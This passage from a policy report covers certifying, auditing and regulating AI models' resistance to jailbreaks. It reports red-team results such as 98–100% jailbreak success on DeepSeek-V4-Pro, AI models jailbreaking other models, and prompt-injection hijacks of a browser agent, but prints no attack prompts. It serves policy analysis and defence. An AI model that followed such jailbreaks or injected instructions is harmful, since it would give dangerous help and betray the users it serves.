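The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards for meeting those requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that meets a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then assume that the company has met the matching part of the law unless they have evidence that it hasn't.

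The Commission asked for standards on robustness and cybersecurity. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers tampering with training data, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Jailbreaks fit best in the second category. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German public had until 15 July to comment on the draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of 12 January 2027.

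CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let urgent AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the public consultation goes well. Their committee will then address the comments in the next version, so the first may contain faults that someone has already pointed out. Because attacks change quickly, an imperfect standard in 2027 is probably better than a polished one in 2029, provided the committee starts the revision at once, as it has promised.

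These standards will lead to less independent certification than many people expect. Under the AI Act, companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. Outside assessors are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already require them. The standards also don't cover a general chatbot unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system.

### Four levels of assurance

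Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and safety decisions. Because no audit can check everything, they propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence to place in an audit.

A level 1 audit would take between a few weeks and a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, though this estimate is very uncertain. The auditors would use an ordinary connection to the model, but could try several versions and switch the safety classifiers on and off. They would do some adversarial testing and rely on the company's statements for most other things. An audit like this should catch a basic failure but could easily miss a jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to develop. One sample conclusion, reached after three weeks, is suitably modest: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably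 assist with novel cyberattacks."

A level 2 audit would take months and cost $1 million or more. Auditors could remove every safeguard, attack the system much harder and repeat some of the company's own tests. They would also check that customers were getting the audited model, which level 1 would not establish.

A level 3 audit would last for years and give auditors access to everything. A level 4 audit would be strict enough to catch deliberate deception, which could matter if, for example, the United States and China wanted to verify an agreement on AI safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leaders. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

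Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI that month to promote such audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of one way to give auditors secure access to private information. Level 2 is therefore still closer to a plan than a service developers could order.

### Licensing the auditors

Several American states have taken up the idea of independent verification organisations, which also appear in the federal bills. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the bodies that build the technology, test it and set the standards should be separate from one another. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, has campaigned for the idea for two years and sponsored California's bill.

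Governor Newsom signed that bill, SB 813, in September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving these organisations and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire an approved organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws would help businesses see which auditors they could hire and were a first step towards more compulsory audits.

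The legislature removed the part of SB 813 most relevant to jailbreaks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, describes a commission that would have written an "advanced safety standard" covering robustness and foreseeable misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not be expert in every industry that uses AI. The final law omits both the commission and the standard, and defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit may involve very little adversarial testing.

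When the law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared state laws in July, Illinois was the only state set to require developers to undergo an audit. From 2028, SB 315 will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary. The full report must describe any important departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. As under California's SB 53, a developer that promised very little could comply with weak safeguards.

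Other governments are at earlier stages. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut can choose up to five organisations for a pilot, which Fathom describes as voluntary. They also report that Virginia has only ordered a study and that an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required an assessment of large developers every six months.

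Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures and no body to discipline bad auditors. They had an interest in delay, but they were largely right. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but none exist for jailbreaks. A shared benchmark, such as the one the industry consortium MLCommons is developing, might eventually provide some.

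### Conditions for the evaluators

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard for evaluators titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must be free to choose their methods, must disclose conflicts of interest (including financial dependence on a developer), and may not accept payment that depends on the result. These conditions would stop a developer from choosing a few easy attacks and paying an evaluator to confirm that those attacks fail.

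AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its 60-day policy to meet this requirement, but the policy makes an exception when Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for privileged access. In those cases, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Evaluators with privileged access may therefore be less free than others to publish a jailbreak.

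An independent evaluator can still be bad at breaking safeguards, and international guidance does not yet address this problem. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers third-party evaluators guidance drawn up by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but it does not cover tests of safeguards. Buyers have to judge an evaluator's skill at jailbreaking by what it has broken before.

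### Certificates that go stale

Certificates go out of date for the same reasons as pre-release tests, and Brundage and colleagues accept that this can happen within days. They propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. A material change to any of these would flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would also review each major release and monitor the running system automatically.

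Kalkar and colleagues would likewise require a new review whenever a developer deploys an updated language model. A large company could afford this. Four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, less than half of one per cent of revenue for any developer the Illinois law covers. Time is the bigger constraint, because an auditor who needs three weeks for each change could not keep up with a developer that updates its safeguards as often as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

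A sensible compromise would be to match the extent of retesting to the size of the change. After a small adjustment, the assessor could rerun every attack that had worked on the system before, which a computer can do overnight. A larger change, such as a new model, a replaced classifier or a new tool for an agent, would require new attacks by skilled people. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on where to draw the line between small and large changes. Developers will prefer to classify their own changes as small.

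Retesting a model after updates is not enough, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. A certificate for jailbreak resistance should therefore also come up for review when a researcher reports a universal jailbreak. The assessor has to hear about the report, so certification depends on a disclosure system like the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The certificate should also describe the test rather than call the model "secure against jailbreaks", a claim that becomes false as soon as anyone finds one. A statement that four named experts found no universal jailbreak in 300 hours stays true, and readers can judge how much it is worth a year later.

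### Who pays the assessor

Developers usually choose and pay their own assessors, and an assessor who fails a client may lose the next contract. California's law allows this arrangement as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents developers from paying for a favorable result, but assessors still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their auditors has caused problems in other industries, and in January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

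Auditor independence rules from finance don't fit AI well. Financial regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them.

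AI developers already have fairly close ties to evaluators and certifiers. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC, which may certify agents that run on Anthropic's models. Buyers should know about both ties, though neither proves that anyone has been lenient.

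Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of AIUC's founders, argues that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game" because weak tests would lead to expensive claims. This is persuasive for everyday losses, such as a jailbroken shopping agent that hands out refunds. It works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy's limit, however many people are hurt. AIUC also writes the standard, approves the auditors and runs the technical tests, a concentration of roles that Fathom's model is meant to avoid.

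Separating payment from the choice of assessor would be better. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have leading developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic has also suggested pooled or government funding, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The fund's managers would need to be independent of the companies, or they would have the same conflict of interest.

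*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with one company. Rotation would help, but only once there are enough competent assessors. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. Such a body could hire a second team to attack a certified product and check whether the first team missed any easy jailbreaks.

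### A passed audit as a legal shield

Companies may want certificates mainly for use in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers an affirmative defence against injury claims if the model was certified at the time. In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could be "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage." A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

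The difference could decide a lawsuit about a jailbreak. Suppose Alder's chatbot is certified in March. In April Mara reports a universal jailbreak, which Alder ignores, and in May a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Under the first draft, Alder might have escaped liability by producing the certificate. The law as passed lets the court also consider the ignored report, which is fairer to the hospital.

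Removing the shield also removed one of the main reasons to volunteer for an audit, particularly as a bad result could be used against the developer in court. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments create a different incentive by requiring audits of the AI they buy, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer would then gain customers by passing, and the people it harmed could still sue.

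## The case for regulating use and building defences outside the model

Testing, disclosure and certification are meant to make models harder to misuse. Some computer scientists and security professionals think governments should instead put most of their effort into repairing insecure software, screening orders for dangerous materials and prosecuting people who do harm. These measures work whichever model a criminal uses, and even if the criminal uses no AI.

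### What a model can't know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be only a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never processes, so a developer could rule out phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails.

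They make a similar point about biological weapons. A terrorist has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen without killing it or catching it, and then spread it. Most of the questions this raises are ordinary biology questions, and a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. Propagandists may not even need false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Even an honest model could summarise news stories for a propagandist, who could then add the misleading part himself.

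None of these people needs a jailbreak. A model that resisted every jailbreak would still write the phishing email, because it would have no reason to refuse.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to attacks with many steps. An attacker might use a model to scan social media, pick targets, write to them and exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. Each request can look innocent, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's own program. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, to help it judge intent better. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the basic security rule of giving any program only the access it needs, and that it creates new opportunities to steal private data.

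Supporters of this approach would put the main defences at the point of attack. For phishing, that means email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training, which companies have spent decades improving. For cyberattacks, defenders should use AI to help find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. To guard against biological weapons, governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials.

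Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in safeguards inside the model. Refusal training deters casual offenders, and some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also want adversarial testing to continue, but to find out what criminals will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. Testing whether someone can misuse a model is pointless, they argue, because someone always can. They want outsiders to do the testing, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking, and can't prevent it, will regret having checked. Supporters of compulsory testing could accept nearly all of this.

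A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That seems right. Email suits the sceptics' argument because almost all email is harmless, whereas few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for hacking and propaganda, and weakest for the chemical and biological weapons that worry governments most. The claim that biological knowledge is the easy part also looks weaker now. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, says DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%.

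Another difficulty is that hospitals, schools and banks have to pay for defences outside the model, even though AI companies helped to create the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and think developers should bear some of the cost, but they know of no legal tool that would make them. They also explain, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), why governments have neglected such defences. Congress has to fund them and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas restricting an AI company may take only one order from the executive. If Washington is as bad at this work as they suggest, relying on these defences alone would be risky.

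### The open letter of June 2026

More than 100 security professionals made a practical version of the argument on 14 June 2026, when they wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the export controls that the US government had imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days earlier. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security flaws. They argued that the reported jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They also said people could get similar help from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

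Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, signed the letter after Anthropic privately showed her the research paper describing the jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the end product was repaired code and scripts for testing the repairs. Defenders do this work every day, and she thinks no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at defensive work. A request to repair a program, like a request to write an email, doesn't show what the user will do with the result.

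The letter's argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug. But he also said that Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete attack without human help, which the public models could not do. That ability was real, but Anthropic was already limiting access to it by restricting both models to vetted partners.

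Not all the signatories opposed regulating AI companies. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate them, and asked for a more transparent process. A month earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June controls arguably had all three. They could still have been justified by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, but the government needed much stronger evidence than it published.

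Controls on a particular model may also miss part of what makes AI dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* stresses the "harness", the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and controls its use. A company in Prague used a much smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few cyber capabilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Anyone can improve a harness without a data centre, so no threshold for computing power will detect such improvements.

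### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the best reason to take the sceptics seriously. No fix reaches every downloaded copy, and users can retrain their copies not to refuse requests, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how weak the built-in safeguards of such a model can be. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine report in *Security Stress Test* (11 May 2026) that the model refused all their harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when asked directly. They then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official API. The jailbreaks required little technical skill and succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

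The public jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 100% of requests to the new model, and an attacker needed only about 15 minutes to use it. The other two jailbreaks took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues did not compare the answers with what an attacker could find elsewhere, so their test doesn't show how much the answers would add to an attacker's capabilities. The test does show that a buyer can learn almost nothing about a model's safeguards by asking it a few forbidden questions.

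GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, was better defended. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. These tasks were dangerous but came with no stated malicious purpose, so the safeguards failed in the way Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI treats all these results as a minimum estimate of how far the model can be misused, because its testers used only prompts and left the model's refusal training in place.

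In July, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. This suggests a serious danger to small organisations with poor security. It does not prove that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Moonshot has since released the model's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

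In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk beyond that of existing tools. The 2026 tests make that judgment look out of date, at least for poorly defended targets. But they also strengthen the broader case for regulating use and building defences outside the model, because tighter safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI have no effect on Kimi K3.

### What American companies are running

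Chinese open-weight models are also spreading through ordinary business. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

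The chairs compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They consider AI harder to deal with, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Much of their concern is about dependence on China, which would remain a problem even if the models were impossible to jailbreak. They also report that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

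They also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This example matters more than the benchmarks because the attacker apparently didn't need a frontier model.

### What rules could still reach

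Governments can't recall an open-weight model, but they can regulate the companies that host it, buy it or prepare it for release.

Hosting services are the most promising target. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most users reach them through a company that hosts them. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, has 320 billion parameters. The hosting company can add classifiers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. They argue that reviewing an account's hundreds of requests together is much easier than judging each one as it arrives, and that the threat of prosecution may deter some users.

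A determined criminal could avoid this rule by choosing a host in a country without it, or by renting bare servers and installing the model himself. CAISI did something similar, for legitimate reasons, when it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. A hosting law would still stop people who lack the money or skill to run a large model, and it would cover the same companies whether the model came from Beijing or California. Hugging Face and similar platforms could refuse to carry copies with their safeguards removed, though this would only make such copies harder to find.

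Procurement rules would protect buyers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban of this kind would prevent a hospital or ministry from unknowingly using an assistant that a member of the public could jailbreak in 15 minutes. It would not stop criminals from running the same model themselves, and it would be hard to enforce unless suppliers had to disclose which model their product uses. A minimum standard for safeguards, regardless of the model's country of origin, would address jailbreaks more directly, since a supplier can put its own classifiers around an open-weight model.

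Buyers would also benefit from faster public testing. The CNAS report that Huxiu translated suggests that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks. CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2, and it published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI a week after the model's release. A week is probably fast enough for most buyers, since replacing a model usually takes them longer than three days.

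Staged release gives defenders access before everyone else. Z.ai used a version of it in August, when it warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and that Z.ai then released it under a licence that allows almost any use.

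A two-week delay is better than none, but Anthropic allows 30 days before it shares details of even the most serious flaws it finds in other people's software. Defenders who used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day could easily have still been waiting for a fix when criminals got the model. A delay of two or three months would be more useful. The United States can't order a Chinese company to wait, but China already requires security assessments of public chatbots and could add a delay for open-weight models with dangerous capabilities.

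Once an open-weight model is released, dangerous parameters can no longer be kept private. Compulsory testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. Testers should remove the safeguards first, because some users will. Washington's voluntary framework excludes open-weight models, so it provides no such check.

Filtering the training data is the only safeguard here that stays with every copy of the model. A developer removes dangerous material before pre-training, so the model never learns it and a jailbreak can extract less. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a programming assistant can do without papers on making viruses more infectious, while much of what a hacker needs to know is how software works. However, users could put some of the knowledge back by retraining the model or giving it the missing papers. Narayanan and Kapoor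 are wary of a related idea, making a trained model "forget" dangerous abilities, because defenders would lose those abilities too. That objection is a good one in cybersecurity, but it is much weaker for the few areas of biology that mostly interest weapon-makers.

A government could go further and forbid its own companies to publish the parameters of very capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it would concentrate the market in a few companies, so that one weakness could affect a huge number of products. It would also push customers towards Chinese models. Defenders sometimes need open models, too. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) credits one with helping to defend Hugging Face in July. A narrow ban could still make sense for a model with exceptional biological abilities, provided no foreign equivalent was already available.

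### How much time closed models' safeguards buy

Supporters of testing accept that open-weight models will eventually catch up, but reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. If safeguards keep those abilities from criminals for several months, defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. CNAS (2026) argues that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

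The delay's usefulness depends on its length. Evaluators estimate this length by finding which older closed model a new open-weight model matches.

| Open-weight model | Who compared it | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, on general ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, on general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
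| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, on cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |
| Zhipu's newest model, September 2026 | A US developer, on building exploits | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

Developers' own figures show a smaller gap. DeepSeek's results implied that its model was only two months behind, but the model did worse on private tests included in CAISI (2026). Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and detecting flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

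The difference was larger on harder tasks. In the tests by AISI and CAISI, the strongest closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In July, then, the safeguards on closed models were still keeping criminals from a capability they could not download. That may have changed soon afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September report from an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own.

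A reasonable estimate of the gap for cyberattacks is therefore four to seven months, and the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight developers could close a gap of this size at least twice before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect.

The maker of a popular browser can find and repair many flaws in four months, but a small hospital needs far longer to replace old equipment that its supplier no longer updates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most need help, and they concede that restricting access to advanced models might be useful for a short time. They also note that defenders eventually gained more than attackers from earlier tools that find flaws automatically, but only after a period in which 15-year-olds could bring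 down leading websites.

The delay also recurs with each new model. If closed developers stay five months ahead and keep their safeguards strong, criminals will always have to work with tools five months older than the defenders' best. Some evidence suggests that safeguards keep criminals off the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found malicious activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but none on Fable or Mythos. However, Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, and Fable had been public for less than three months. The South Korean attacks show that criminals can also do a lot of damage with weaker models, and safeguards on Fable do not delay attacks that use those models.

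AI companies now ask for more defences outside their models. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from AI and security firms, warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. The companies have an interest in sharing the burden, but they are right about the urgency. If a government waits for a dangerous closed model before funding security repairs in hospitals, it will probably still be recruiting staff when the open-weight equivalent arrives.

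## Do reasoning models need rules of their own?

Laws in the EU and California determine which models to regulate mainly by how much computing power was used to train them, and neither depends on whether a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some researchers think that regulation should take this reasoning into account, because the extra text may give attackers more opportunities and a jailbroken reasoning model may stay jailbroken for longer. There is plenty of research on whether reasoning weakens safeguards, though much of it is contradictory, and less on how long a jailbreak lasts.

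### Evidence that reasoning weakens safeguards

Nolan reported in the Fortune article *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025) that one attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% with a natural amount and at least 80% with extended reasoning. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) that reasoning models could also jailbreak other models, succeeding 97% of the time across all combinations of models.

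The result reported in Fortune shows that an attack designed for reasoning models can work against them, but it doesn't show how they compare with ordinary models against other attacks. The 97% figure is a reason to worry about who can use reasoning models, but it doesn't mean that their own safeguards are weak, since a model that is good at attacking others can still resist attacks itself.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative, and many recent "hybrid" models allow this. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives Qwen3-8B a safety score of 75.6% with reasoning off and 52.0% with it on. For Pangu-7B, another small model, the score fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. The paper suggests that each reasoning step gives an attacker another chance to get the model to comply. That is plausible, but these scores alone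 don't establish it.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers ten hybrid models, which tended to be less safe with slow reasoning than with fast on four sets of harmful requests that involved no jailbreak. When the researchers added 56 jailbreak techniques, this pattern no longer held for every model. Reasoning seemed to help OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air resist the more robust techniques.

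### Evidence that it strengthens them

OpenAI made the best-known case for reasoning as a defence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more inference-time compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) so that they could reason for longer. They did not train either model against the attacks. On tasks with one clearly correct answer, such as an arithmetic problem with misleading text planted in it, attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

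Requests for harmful material gave less encouraging results. Zaremba and colleagues let an AI attacker revise each request up to 25 times, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. They attribute this more to the grading than to the models. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, so a helpful answer might not have broken OpenAI's rules.

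Longer reasoning probably slowed human testers trying to jailbreak o1-preview, but it did not stop them. Forty testers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, so the benefit did not rise steadily, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

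*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found a much larger benefit. Young ran an automated attack that adapts over several turns against ten models, using the same 100 harmful requests for each. It succeeded on 97% of requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2 but only 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture. The average number of turns needed rose from 1.6 to 17.2.

This result comes from one pair of models. Young treats them as one model in two modes, but Moonshot released them separately, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. Another reasoning model in the test, Cogito 2.1, complied with 96% of requests. The model that wrote the attacks was also the main grader, and an independent grader agreed with it on 79% of a sample of conversations. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a 55-point gap, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

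*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025), from that year's LLMSEC workshop, tested three reasoning models and three similar ordinary ones with 35 attacks and found almost no overall difference in vulnerability. On average, 42.5% of attempts succeeded against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the ordinary ones. The pairs were not exact matches. In one, the reasoning model had 49 billion parameters and the ordinary one 70 billion.

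Even this small advantage depends on the mixture of attacks. Seventeen of the 35 were role-play jailbreaks, so they dominate the average. If each of the seven types of attack counts equally, attacks succeed slightly more often on the reasoning models (45.1%) than on the ordinary ones (44.4%). The gap is much larger for some types. Requests for malicious web scripts succeeded on 4% of attempts against reasoning models and 33% against ordinary ones, while an automated multi-step jailbreak succeeded on 63% of attempts against reasoning models and 31% against ordinary ones. That jailbreak worked far better on DeepSeek's reasoning model (81.5%) than on its ordinary one (3.7%), but in the Llama pair it worked better on the ordinary model.

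### How all of these results can be true

The attack reported in Fortune exploits reasoning, while Young's does not, and Young warns that the benefit may disappear against attacks that do. A reasoning model's average resistance to general attacks can therefore improve while the model remains very weak against one specialised technique.

They also used different models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust. Reasoning gives a model more chances to apply its safety rules, but this helps only if training has taught it to apply them to prompts like the attacker's. The hypothesis could explain why reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models and hurt Qwen3-8B. If it is correct, a law encouraging longer reasoning would help the least robust models least. The GPT-OSS models are robust only in relative terms, since Young's attack still succeeded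 on 78% of requests to the smaller one.

Grading also varies. Some graders count any relevant information as harmful, even if the developer's policy allows it, while others check only whether the model refused. These choices can determine whether reasoning appears to help, particularly when the requested information has both innocent and criminal uses.

Safeguards around a model can matter more than whether it reasons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8. With reasoning on, 31.5% of attempts to hijack the agent succeeded without the extra safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. With the safeguards on and reasoning off, none succeeded. These attacks were prompt injections, so the figures may not carry over to jailbreaks.

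Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the reasoning. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), it is unclear whether longer thinking helps a model resist manipulation or whether attacks steer it towards harm early on. The paper describes earlier research in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised a harmful prompt and seemed likely to refuse through most of their reasoning, but their tendency to refuse dropped sharply just before they answered. If this pattern is common, developers should concentrate on the step from reasoning to answer, and lengthening the reasoning may achieve little.

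### What visible reasoning gives away

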